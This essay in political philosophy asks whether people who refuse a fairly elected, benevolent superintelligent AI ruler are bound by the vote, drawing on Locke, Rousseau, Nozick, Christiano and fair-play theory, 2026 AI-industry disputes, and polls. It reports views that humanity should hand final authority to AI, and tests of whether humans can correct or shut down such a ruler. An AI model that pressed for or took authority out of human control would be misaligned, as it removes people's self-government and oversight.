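# Claims of dissenting minorities against a majority-authorized superintelligent ruler

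## Who refuses, what they refuse, and what the majority is said to have authorized

The claims of dissenting minorities against a superintelligent ruler are a problem in political philosophy about what a majority may do to people who refuse its choice of ruler. A superintelligent ruler is an AI far more capable than any person or institution that also holds final authority to make and enforce rules for everyone. Suppose that most of the world's adults vote to install one. The campaign is fair, the count is honest, and the ruler turns out to be competent and benevolent. It cures diseases, keeps the peace and treats people decently. Some people still refuse it. A refuser is someone who has explicitly declined to accept the ruler's authority, which takes more than voting no or keeping silent. Refusing is like rejecting a parliament's right to pass laws, rather than opposing a tax it has passed.

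The generous assumptions rule out easy grounds for refusing, such as a cruel or incompetent ruler or a rigged vote. The refuser is left with only the claim that nobody may set a ruler over another person without that person's agreement, however good the ruler. Philosophers have argued about that claim for centuries as it applies to states, but very few have applied it to an AI, so most conclusions about the AI case are inferences from older arguments.

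Nobody can emigrate from a worldwide ruler, so staying under its rule is not evidence of accepting it. States usually tell residents who reject their authority that they may leave, and can then treat those who stay as having accepted their terms. This reply is weaker than it sounds, since emigrants give up homes, jobs and often a language, but they do have somewhere else to live.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an order a singleton, meaning a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. This power matters to refusers because, even if a singleton set land aside for people who want out, they would live there only with its permission and could not hold the land if it changed its mind. Emigrants from an ordinary state are better placed because the state they move to can protect them from the one they left.

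### Three kinds of refuser

Some refusers ask only to be left to protect themselves. Robert Nozick used the term "independent" for someone who joins no protective agency (a private firm that people pay to protect them) and enforces her own rights. An independent under a superintelligent ruler would keep her own locks and weapons, decide for herself whether a neighbour had wronged her, and collect her own damages. She rejects the ruler's claim to be the only judge. Her neighbours fear that she will judge badly and punish an innocent person.

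A holdout community refuses as a group and wants to keep living by its own rules. For example, a valley of four thousand people might want to run its own schools, courts and clinics without the ruler's help. Such a community asks for more than the independent does, because it wants to govern. Its claim against the ruler is also a claim to authority over children who never refused anything and adults who later change their minds.

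The conscientious refuser asks for the least. He may live in an ordinary city, obey the traffic laws and use the hospitals, but he withholds the labour, data or money that keeps the ruler running, because he thinks it wrong for a machine to rule human beings. His refusal does not change the ruler's authority over anyone else, and others lose only his contribution, which is small unless many people join him.

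Because of these differences, an answer to one refuser's claim may not answer another's. Releasing the conscientious refuser from the duty to contribute gives him roughly what he wants. The same release would leave the independent still subject to the ruler's police, and it would do nothing for the valley's courts.

### Permission to coerce and the duty to obey

"The ruler has authority" can mean that the ruler has legitimacy, which is moral permission to coerce people, or that people have a political obligation, which is a moral duty to do what the ruler commands because the ruler commands it. A ruler can have legitimacy even if no one has a duty to obey it.

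Suppose a dangerous infection reaches a city, and the ruler orders everyone exposed to stay indoors for ten days. One of them is a nurse who has refused the ruler's authority from the start. She tests herself, and by the eighth day she knows that she can't infect anyone. The ruler still makes no exception for her, because exceptions would tempt people less careful than she is. Many would say that the ruler may lock her door, because the rule saves lives and two more days indoors is a small burden. But if she has no duty to obey the ruler as such, she does nothing wrong by climbing out of the window on day eight. Her neighbours' health did give her a strong reason to stay in during the first week, but she would have had that reason without any order.

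An argument that the ruler may use force against refusers does not show that they do wrong by evading that force. It would also have to explain why the command itself creates a duty for people who never accepted the commander. People who say the vote settles the matter usually want it to establish both the ruler's permission to use force and the refusers' duty to obey, but whether it can do so is a separate question.

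### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly in the autumn of 2026 about handing authority to AI. One strand of the argument began with Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In October, he told a Harvard audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes growing control of governments and companies, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" and not because they agreed it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published the lecture on November 18 as a personal view, in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company with this attitude, who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone and did not prefer that outcome, but saw no other option.

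In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person can, keeping control from it looks irrational or even unethical, much as it would be odd to insist on driving when self-driving cars kill fewer people. Mills also cited a years-old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. According to the report, Amodei also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Mills relied on unnamed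 sources for the employees' views, so the report is fair evidence that the view exists at Anthropic but can't reliably show how common it is.

Rival executives had already objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

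Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He rejected letting AI govern society but often welcomed letting it finish a task such as designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own essays and plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders can still reasonably be read as supporting a handover.

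Amodei's stated position has a gap concerning people who refuse a superintelligent ruler chosen by a majority. It commits Amodei to both democratic processes and self-determination, and a fair vote to install such a ruler would set the two against each other, because a democratic process would end self-government for everyone, including those who did not want that. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines, nor would they if they had the chance. That is a strong objection to the situation in 2026, but a successful referendum would answer it without resolving the refusers' complaint.

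### How many people might refuse

Given current American opinion, the referendum would probably fail. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) published results from a Blue Rose Research poll that asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In Teslo's paraphrase of the questions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticized an earlier Blue Rose survey for leading with its most alarming number and for testing a political advertisement that contained a baseless forecast of job losses. Neither criticism applies directly to the newer questions, but the 59% figure comes from a single firm.

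Answers are more favorable when surveys ask about competence. The Collective Intelligence Project polled 1,103 people in 69 countries and found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% for an earlier round of the survey. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports 58% for a similar statement about local elected representatives, and the difference in wording hardly explains the gap. It also reports that 28% agreed with a statement closer to the question of rule, that an AI should set aside existing rules or overrule the authorities when it calculates that the result would be better.

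Support also seems to depend on how much power the AI would have. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites an older survey in which 25% favoured "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". It also cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. None of these questions was about giving an AI the final say over everything.

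No poll measures how many people would refuse a superintelligent ruler's authority. A person who tells a pollster that she dislikes the idea of AI rule might well accept it after losing a fair vote, as people accept governments they voted against. But if only one in ten of the Americans who reject a world run by superintelligent AI refused its authority, they would be about 6% of adults, or more than ten million people.

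### Rulers whose reasons the ruled cannot follow

Voters who choose a human government can follow, at least roughly, what it does and why. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government have always relied on this without stating it. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to assess the reasons behind political power. Philip Pettit considers people free only if they can contest what their rulers do. Joseph Raz accepted that a ruler may have authority over people who do better by following it, provided they can check its record. Each requirement assumes what Rost calls cognitive comparability, rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled.

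Rost sets six tests and applies them to a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, which humans may override and must periodically reauthorize.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control it? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
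| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure; better institutions might fix it |
| Resilience | Can the wider system carry on if it breaks down? | Structural failure; better institutions might fix it |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand answers from it and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might remove, though Rost calls this contested |

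Rost's legitimacy test covers more than whether a ruler may use force. It depends on the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. An AI is opaque if people lack the tools to see its reasoning, and engineers may one day supply those tools. If people could see all of its reasoning and still not follow it, the AI is incomprehensible, and no tool will help. Rost expects incomprehensibility, since an AI that governs better by thinking in ways humans cannot would lose its advantage if it had to stop. The non-domination test concerns what a ruler is able to do, even if it never does it, so a benevolent ruler that nobody could stop still fails. The failures also occur together. A central bank can be secretive and yet answer to a legislature that understands monetary policy, but no legislature could make up for an AI's obscurity through shrewd questioning, because its members could not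 understand the answers.

Rost excludes world government from the paper, so applying the tests to a global ruler is an inference. Most of the tests are harder for a ruler with final authority to pass, because its mandate has no limits and humans cannot override it. Assuming the ruler is competent and benevolent reduces the worry about breakdown, but not the concerns about legitimacy and non-domination.

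Rost considers the objection that such a ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, sentencing algorithms and other existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any ruler wiser than its subjects could pass them. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes may reasonably say that the tests beg the question.

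Rost's argument seems to give refusers the same complaint as everyone else, because if nobody can follow the ruler's reasons, the people who voted for it cannot either. The natural reply, which Rost does not make, is that a person can waive this complaint for herself, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon operate without understanding the surgery. Those who voted yes have arguably waived it, but the refusers have not, and the voters' consent does not waive it for them.

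Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, draws the more drastic conclusion that people should prevent the deployment of governing AI. Lazar argues that any power of some over others, whatever its purpose, raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Answering them takes more than good ends. The power must also be exercised with explanation, due process and a way to contest decisions and remove whoever makes them, and whoever holds it must have authority that comes from the people governed. Making an AI reliably serve human interests meets only the requirement of good ends. Lazar thinks systems remotely like existing ones would very likely fail the other two requirements, and would keep them out of government until someone solves those problems, if anyone can.

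Lazar does not discuss a fair majority vote, which seems to answer the question of who. Some of the argument is weaker against a competent and benevolent ruler, because Lazar's worry about liberty relies on AI being unpredictable. The worry about self-determination is less affected. Lazar understands self-determination as people actually shaping the world by their own values, and a single vote that stops them from ever doing so again fits that description badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also ends up favouring not building superintelligence, for the practical reason that every other alternative to a handover Mowshowitz knows of looks either worse or too unstable to last.

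Not building the ruler would give the refusers everything they ask for. It would also let them veto the cures and the peace that the majority voted for, and some of that majority would die of diseases the ruler could have cured.

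## Whether a majority vote binds those who refused

People who think the vote binds those who refused usually reason in four steps. First, most people agreed to the ruler. Second, when a group has to act as one, the majority's decision counts as the group's. Third, the refusers belong to the group. Fourth, the group's decision therefore binds them. The first step is true by assumption, and most people accept the second for clubs, councils and parliaments. The third is the hardest to establish, because the refusers deny that they belong to any group that could choose a ruler for them.

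### Consent before the first vote

The classic defence of majority rule, in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), begins with unanimous agreement. Locke holds that people are by nature free, equal and independent, and that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting. Any number of them may agree to form a community, and from then on the majority decides for all its members. He argues that a single body has to move one way, and that it goes where the greater force carries it, which he takes to be the majority. A member who could ignore any decision he disliked would have given up nothing by joining, so the agreement would be meaningless. The community also could not wait for everyone to consent to each later act, because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and those who attend disagree.

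The argument about force is weak because the larger side is not always the stronger one, and strength doesn't give anyone a right to command. The argument about empty agreements is better, but it applies only to people who made an agreement.

Locke writes that founders need nobody else's permission to unite because their union does not reduce the freedom of people who do not join, who are "left as they were in the liberty of the state of nature". Locke never considered the referendum, but by his reasoning the majority may place themselves under a superintelligent ruler without giving it authority over people who declined. A ruler that enforces its rules on everyone does not leave refusers as they were, so the majority would need some other justification for creating it.

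Membership in an existing state may not supply the consent a refuser withheld, even if that state approves the ruler by majority vote. If she had joined the state, she would arguably have just lost a vote inside her own community, but few people ever explicitly joined theirs. Even those who did, on Locke's account, gave the majority only the power needed for the purposes of the union, such as safety and secure property. An advocate could say that the ruler provides safety, but it is doubtful that people who joined a community to protect themselves thereby authorized it to give up lawmaking for good.

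Jean-Jacques Rousseau raises a similar question in *The Social Contract* (1762), asking what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answers that majority voting is itself a convention, which people must have accepted unanimously at least once. In the chapter *Voting*, he concludes that people who oppose the founding agreement do not stop the others from going ahead, but are left out of it as "foreigners among citizens".

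Rousseau also explains how citizens can lose a vote and remain free. The assembly asks what the general will is, roughly the will that citizens share as members with a common interest, rather than what each voter prefers. An outvoted citizen learns that he was mistaken about the general will. Someone might say that the refusers were likewise mistaken about what humanity wants. But a refuser can agree that most people want the ruler and still deny that their common will includes her own.

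Refusers are asking for roughly the status of a foreigner. A government may coerce a foreigner in some ways, such as stopping her from stealing or driving dangerously, but it can't claim her allegiance. Unlike a foreigner, though, refusers would have no state of their own to take them back and speak up for them.

### Residence as consent

Rousseau considers opponents of the social contract foreigners only until the state exists. After that, he says in the same chapter, living in its territory counts as consent. A note to the passage limits this to free states, because elsewhere a person may stay because of family, property, violence or the lack of a refuge, and then staying no longer shows that he consents. Everyone who refuses a worldwide ruler lacks a refuge, so Rousseau's restriction defeats the argument from residence, however free the ruler leaves people in other ways. The restriction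 makes sense because an act can express consent only if someone who did not consent could have acted differently.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) made fun of the same move. In his story, people sell shares in their rights over themselves until everyone owns one share in everyone else, and a great shareholders' meeting decides everything for everybody, much as a modern democracy does. A few young people refuse to sign. Some directors argue that they consented tacitly by growing up under the corporation and staying in its area, but few others accept this because they think tacit consent is worthless. The directors eventually let the young people leave, but no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months, so they have strong reasons to stay and become shareholders. A superintelligent ruler could perhaps build a settlement that lasts, but refusers who moved there would still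 be in its power.

### Can numbers create a right?

Nozick denies, in a remark about private protection firms, that the size of a majority is enough by itself to bind people who never consented. Such a firm has only the rights that its clients transfer to it, so each of its powers comes from a right that some individual already had. People could gain a new power over someone by combining only if individuals had rights to do something provided that 51 or 85 percent of the others agreed, and Nozick says nobody has rights like that.

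Suppose one neighbour wants to choose your doctor for you because she chooses better than you do. She has no right to. If forty neighbours vote thirty-nine to one that she may, Nozick would say she still has none, because none of the thirty-nine had such a right to give her. By the same reasoning, a billion voters cannot give a ruler authority over a refuser that none of them had.

The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the premise also rules out much of what democracies do. For example, outvoted citizens would have no duty to pay for public parks. Nozick accepted such results and thought that no state could justifiably do more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. In this passage he also asserts, without argument, that rights never depend on percentages. A democrat can answer that some decisions have to be joint. A town on a river can have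 only one flood wall, and a fair vote about its height may give the town a right that no single resident had. The democrat must still explain why the vote would create that right, because the need for a single wall shows only that the town has to make a joint decision.

Nozick's *Tale of the Slave* attacks the idea that having a vote makes the difference between slavery and freedom. In the first of its nine cases, you are the slave of a brutal master. In the second, he beats you only for breaking stated rules, and in the third, he shares things out among his slaves by need and merit. In the fourth, he requires only three days' work a week. In the fifth, he lets you earn wages in the city if you send him three-sevenths of them, but he can still change that share, call you back in an emergency and forbid dangerous hobbies that threaten his income.

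In the sixth case of Nozick's tale of the slave, the master lets all of his 10,000 slaves except you vote on matters that include how much of your earnings to take and what to forbid you. In the seventh, you may join their discussions. In the eighth, they promise to look at your ballot if they are tied, which has never happened. In the last, they count your vote along with theirs, although it changes the result only if they are tied. Nozick asks which step made this no longer the tale of a slave.

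The tale shows that one vote among thousands gives a person almost no control over her own life, but it doesn't show that the ninth case is slavery. Many small changes can add up to a large one without any single step making the difference, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. The last step also changes something other than control, because after it nobody in the group has a standing that she lacks.

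A tenth case, which is not Nozick's, extends the tale to a superintelligent ruler. The voters decide by majority to hand all their powers to a wise and kind ruler that no later vote can remove, and you vote against it. This roughly returns you to the third case, with a single kind master who shares things out by need and merit, except that everyone else is now under the master too. Anyone who thinks equal voting ended your slavery in the ninth case has reason to worry that the tenth brings it back.

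### Treating the majority as inferiors

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has probably best explained how an equal vote can create a duty without consent. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) starts from the principle that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this involves, and their judgments are biased, so a society that imposed one person's view would place that person above the rest. Christiano therefore adds that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which he calls public equality. An equal say in collective decisions achieves this because people with opposing views of justice can each see that their judgment counted as much as anyone else's.

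Christiano derived the duty to obey through a further step in an earlier article, *The Authority of Democracy* (2004). He argued that someone who defies the result of an equal vote puts her own judgment above that of everyone who took part, and so treats them as inferiors. This supplies what Nozick said was missing, because she can owe the duty to her fellow citizens whether or not she agreed to anything.

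Whether a refuser treats others as inferiors depends on what she does. Someone who breaks open the flood wall decides for the whole town, while a conscientious refuser who withholds his data decides only for himself, and it is hard to see how that insults anybody. The valley of four thousand that keeps its own courts is in between, since it decides for its own dissenters and perhaps for neighbours who have disputes with its members. Christiano's argument is therefore a stronger case for binding refusers to common rules on matters like pandemics, where one person's choice affects everyone, than for binding them to accept the ruler's authority in general.

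Christiano also argues that a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, because such a decision destroys the public equality that gave the vote its authority. On this view, people have no duty to obey the decision, rather than a duty that other considerations outweigh.

Another limit concerns persistent minorities, which are groups of significant size that almost never get their way in votes. This is usually because a larger group shares few of their preferences and can win without them. Members of a persistent minority can vote but have no real means of affecting the law. Christiano thinks this undercuts the majority's authority, and proposes partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation as a remedy. Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, arguing that the majoritarian idea of democracy conflicts with political equality.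 In Abizadeh's view, it ignores the power that comes from numbers, so it can't explain why members of persistent minorities are unequal even though their votes count the same.

### A vote that ends voting

Christiano holds that if a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, even that small a violation can justify overturning its decision. Installing a ruler with final authority would take away every citizen's vote on every later question. If excluding one citizen destroys the legislature's authority over that matter, a referendum that installs such a ruler should lack authority too, although Christiano does not discuss such a case.

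An advocate of the ruler can reply that the barred citizen is insulted because everyone else keeps the vote, and that if all people lose it together, nobody ranks below anybody else. That is true of rank among humans, but Christiano also defends an equal say because it helps correct for other people's biases and lets people feel at home in the world they live in. Everyone loses both benefits when voting ends. The ruler's good judgment might replace the protection against bias, but it could hardly give people the sense of having helped to shape their world.

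The majority and the refusers also lose different things, because the majority live under the arrangement they chose while the refusers live under one they rejected. Losing one vote does not usually make a group a persistent minority, since it can persuade people and win the next vote, but these refusers will have no later vote to win. On Christiano's account, a large enough group of refusers would then have a claim to partial autonomy or consultation. That suits the valley better than the independent, who is not a group of significant size and would get nothing.

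Rousseau reached a similar result by a different argument. In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, another chapter of *The Social Contract*, he argues that a people may hand over power but not its will. A ruler's commands can count as the people's will as long as the people are free to oppose them and do not. But a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. If he is right, even a unanimous vote could not create permanent authority, and those who voted yes would have no more duty to obey than those who refused.

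Public equality requires that people can see that a benevolent ruler advances everyone's interests equally, even if it does so better than any parliament would. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, similarly argues that when those in power govern through computer systems, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that their government is legitimate and has proper authority. People under the ruler could check some results, such as how long the inhabitants of different regions live, but if its reasoning was beyond them, as Rost expects, they could not check how it weighed one person's religion against another's safety.

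Christiano leaves room to defend such a ruler, because he treats democracy's value as conditional. An undemocratic institution may be justified where democracy produces severe injustice and the alternative would do much better. Christiano doubts that such cases are common, because robust democracies have protected basic rights better than authoritarian states. That record covers only human rulers, though, and doesn't count against a ruler assumed to be benevolent. But this defense doesn't rely on the referendum, since the good results would justify the ruler just as well if nobody had voted. Duties that don't depend on a vote need a separate argument.

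Even if a referendum has full authority, it might not pass that authority on to everything the ruler does. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* describes "authority gaps", laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not morally bind its subjects. A democratic origin can give some laws a binding force they would otherwise lack, but the only democratic origin of a law the ruler makes in its twentieth year in power is one old vote on a different question. Equal voting therefore supports a ruler with a limited mandate, which people can renew or withdraw, much better than one with final authority.

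### How large the majority should be

Some people would accept a vote on the ruler but think 51 percent is too small a majority. In *Voting*, Rousseau proposes that graver questions should require a majority closer to unanimity, and that a smaller margin may be enough when the matter is urgent. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock expressed a similar trade-off mathematically in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

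In *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which votes she will lose. Let *k* be the number of voters who must agree before the group can act. The external cost, E(*k*), is what she expects to lose from decisions that others make against her wishes. It falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when she can block any decision. The decision cost, D(*k*), is the time and effort it takes to get *k* people to agree, and it rises with *k*. The best rule sets *k* to minimize E(*k*) + D(*k*), and there is no general reason for that number to be a bare majority.

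Suppose a group of 100 voters requires *k* votes to make a decision, with an external cost of E = 100 − *k* and a decision cost of D = *k*²/120. Requiring one more person's agreement lowers the external cost by 1 and raises the decision cost by about *k*/60. These changes are equal when *k* is 60, so the group should require 60 votes. If bargaining were easier, the required number would be higher.

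| Decision costs | D(*k*) | Best *k* | Total cost at best *k* | Total cost at 51 votes | Total cost at unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *k*²/120 | 60 | 70 | 70.7 | 83.3 |
| Cut by a quarter | *k*²/160 | 80 | 60 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| Cut by 40 percent | *k*²/200 | 100 | 50 | 62.0 | 50 |

An AI able to govern the world could presumably also make agreement much easier to reach. It could explain a proposal to billions of people in their own languages, find out what each person objects to and redraft the terms. The abilities that make the ruler attractive therefore weaken the case for installing it by a bare majority. This is an inference from the model, which is much older than the technology.

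Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe simple existing tools of this kind, such as Polis, which collects people's statements, lets participants rate them and picks out those that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. Newer systems use language models to write statements for a whole group and predict how each member would rate them. Revel and Pénigaud favour using such tools to help people understand one another, but warn against letting the tools make binding decisions. Prediction is a particular danger for refusers, because correctly predicting that someone would agree does not mean she has agreed.

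Easier bargaining would not necessarily produce unanimity either. The example assumes that decision costs rise smoothly, but the last few people may hold out for better terms, and some refusers will not accept the ruler on any terms. An AI's patience and skill could win over this second group only by manipulation, which is worse than failing to persuade them. Easier bargaining can still reduce the number of people who refuse and make it practical to negotiate separate terms with them.

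The high stakes also favor a rule closer to unanimity. A person who loses a vote on a permanent ruler loses her say in everything decided later, so her external cost is unusually high. If that cost is two-thirds higher than in the example, the best rule is unanimity even at the original decision costs.

Urgency favors a lower threshold, since delay is very harmful if people die of curable diseases while the negotiations continue. Doubling the original decision costs lowers the best *k* to 30, although a group choosing a single ruler would have to require at least 51, since otherwise two camps could each install their own. Urgency is the best argument for a bare majority, but it is weaker if an AI can design the cures without governing anyone. Amodei drew this distinction between finishing a task and ruling a society.

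Buchanan and Tullock thought that people should choose the voting rule itself unanimously, and they used their model to explain why everyone might agree to less than unanimity for later decisions. The model can't replace the consent that Locke and Rousseau required, because a refuser who never agreed to share decisions with the majority can accept the calculation and still say that it doesn't apply to her.

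### Who gets to vote

The calculation also takes its 100 voters as given. Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy* divides the question of who may take part into three issues: how many of a group's members to include, whether some non-members should also vote, and where the group's boundaries lie. The organizers of a worldwide vote would still have to decide whether to count the world as one electorate or as many, even though the last two issues seem settled because nobody lives outside the world.

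Suppose the world consists of three regions with 50, 30 and 20 voters, and the ruler receives 45 votes in the first, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. The ruler wins by 55 votes to 45, even though the two smaller regions each reject it by four to one. It would govern everyone if the world counts as one electorate, but only the largest region if each region decides for itself. The voters cannot settle which method is right by holding another vote, because they would first have to decide how to count that one. Rousseau raised the underlying problem in reply to the jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought that a people could give itself to a king. Rousseau argued that one should first examine how a group becomes a people before examining how it gives itself to a king.

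Christiano answers the boundary problem by arguing that equal voting suits people with roughly equal stakes. The clearest example is what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Many modern states are common worlds, partly because earlier governments made them so through shared laws, schools and courts. Christiano hopes for a global political community eventually, but thinks that people in different states now have less closely connected interests and should deal with one another through fair negotiation.

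A superintelligent ruler would quickly turn the whole planet into a common world, since everyone's prospects would depend on its decisions. But that would happen after the referendum, so it is circular to use the connections the ruler will create to justify the electorate that installs it. This is like annexing a neighbouring country and then counting its people in the vote on annexation. An advocate could reply that the proposal itself gives everyone a stake, so everyone should vote on it. That is a good reason to give the valley's four thousand inhabitants a vote if the referendum goes ahead, but it does not show that the other eight billion people may put the valley's government to a vote.

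Children and people not yet born have the largest stake in a permanent ruler but no vote. About a century after the referendum, almost nobody living under the ruler would have voted in it. Rousseau says parents can provide for their children's welfare but can't permanently give away their children's liberty. He concludes that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary. The ruler could hold a new vote in each generation and step down if it lost, but it would then have final authority only until the next vote.

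## Fair play and benefits that were declined

The vote might bind refusers, and so might the benefits they receive. The ruler will keep them safe and healthy however they voted, and many people think that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens. Philosophers call this the principle of fair play.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise by rules and so restrict their liberty, he wrote, those who have submitted to the rules have a right to similar submission from those who benefited. Participants owe this duty to one another, even if officials enforce the rules. John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes alongside Hart's. Rawls set four conditions:

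- The scheme is just and benefits everyone in it.
- It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperating takes some sacrifice, or at least restricts a person's liberty.
- Someone who stopped cooperating while the others carried on would still benefit.

Under these conditions, a person who has accepted the benefits must do his part. Hart wrote of people who had merely benefited, and the difference matters a great deal to people who refuse the benefits. Simmons illustrates it with a mad doctor who kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer. You have benefited from the drug without ever accepting it.

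As Hart worded it, the principle would bind nearly every refuser, because it doesn't require consent and refusers continue to benefit. It would also answer Nozick's claim that people acting together can't gain a right over someone that none of them had alone, because each person who obeyed the ruler would gain a claim on the refuser by obeying. Nozick recognized the threat to his view and remarked that the principle seemed to make unanimous consent to coercive government unnecessary.

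### The loudspeakers and the thrown books

Nozick argues against the principle with an example. Some of your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and decide to use it for entertainment. They assign every adult, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. Your turn comes after 138 days, during which you have sometimes opened your window to listen and laughed at the stories. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn, because you may know that 364 days of entertainment are not worth a day of your own time.

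The obvious repair is to require a share only from people who gain more than they give up. Nozick replies that what you give up includes whatever else you would have done with your day, such as going hiking. Even if you gain overall, the broadcasts may barely be worth your trouble while your neighbours treasure them, and it is unclear why you should owe as much as they do. You might also want a different programme, with readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy, and taking your turn would make the existing one harder to change. A refuser who wants human institutions back could likewise object that obeying the ruler makes the existing arrangement harder to change.

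In another of Nozick's examples, someone throws books into people's houses and demands payment. He may not take your money for a book you never ordered, even if you have nothing better to spend it on. His claim is even weaker if he gets his exercise by throwing books. Nozick adds that people certainly may not charge for unrequested benefits that they lose nothing by providing.

Nozick also argues that owing something does not mean others may force you to provide it. If you promise never to force me to do a job, and I then promise to do it, I owe you the job but you may not force me to do it. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, answers that any moral obligation may in principle be enforced, as long as the penalties are proportionate. Nozick's promise is an unusual case, so it shows only that a fair-play obligation would not always permit coercion.

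### Taking a benefit

Simmons thinks these examples defeat only a crude version of the principle, in which a scheme can bind people who merely happen to benefit from it. On his view, people owe a share only for benefits they have accepted. Someone accepts a benefit by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. Taking it willingly and knowingly means that she understands that other people's cooperation produced it, does not regard it as forced on her, and thinks it is worth what she must contribute in return.

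Acceptance in this sense is different from consent. In Simmons's example, a neighbourhood's tap water goes bad, and a majority votes to dig a well at everyone's expense. Jones votes against it and announces that nothing could make him agree. His neighbours dig the well anyway, and he soon starts taking some of the water home every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Simmons says that Jones now owes his share even though he never consented.

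Simmons calls well water a readily available benefit because people can easily do without it. A police patrol provides an open benefit, which people can avoid only by changing how they live or moving away. People can accept open benefits, but most don't. Suppose the residents of a district take turns tending its gardens. Willie enjoys the gardens but would rather live among weeds than give up his weekends. Simmons denies that Willie is a free rider, though the neighbours would probably call him one. He compares Willie to a travelling salesman who works in the district and enjoys the gardens just as much. Everyone would laugh if the residents ordered the salesman to help.

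Most refusers are in Willie's position on public safety. They like being safe, but would rather be less safe than have the ruler. The exception is the conscientious refuser who uses the ruler's hospitals while withholding his money and labour. He is more like Jones, so on Simmons's account he may owe more than any other refuser, even though he asks for the least. Any debt would cover only a share of the hospitals' costs, not obedience on unrelated matters. And if he has appendicitis and the ruler's hospitals have replaced all the others, it is doubtful that he takes the treatment willingly.

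Simmons doubts that fair play binds the citizens of any actual state, because few of them regard the state's benefits as products of their cooperation. Most think the government sells them protection in return for their taxes. People whose safety came from a machine would have even less reason to credit one another for it.

### Goods that nobody can do without

Simmons's account has the uncomfortable result that Willie can value a benefit, receive all of it and owe nothing because he dislikes what he would have to do in return. That seems harmless for gardens but less so for defence. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) points out that Nozick's examples all concern things of little value. Klosko imagines a small country whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, and one man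 decides not to serve because enough others will serve to keep him safe. Klosko says that he is a free rider, even though others set up the scheme around him. He says the same of a driver who ignores pollution rules when the air is becoming dangerous, and of a resident who keeps watering his lawn during a drought that threatens the harvest.

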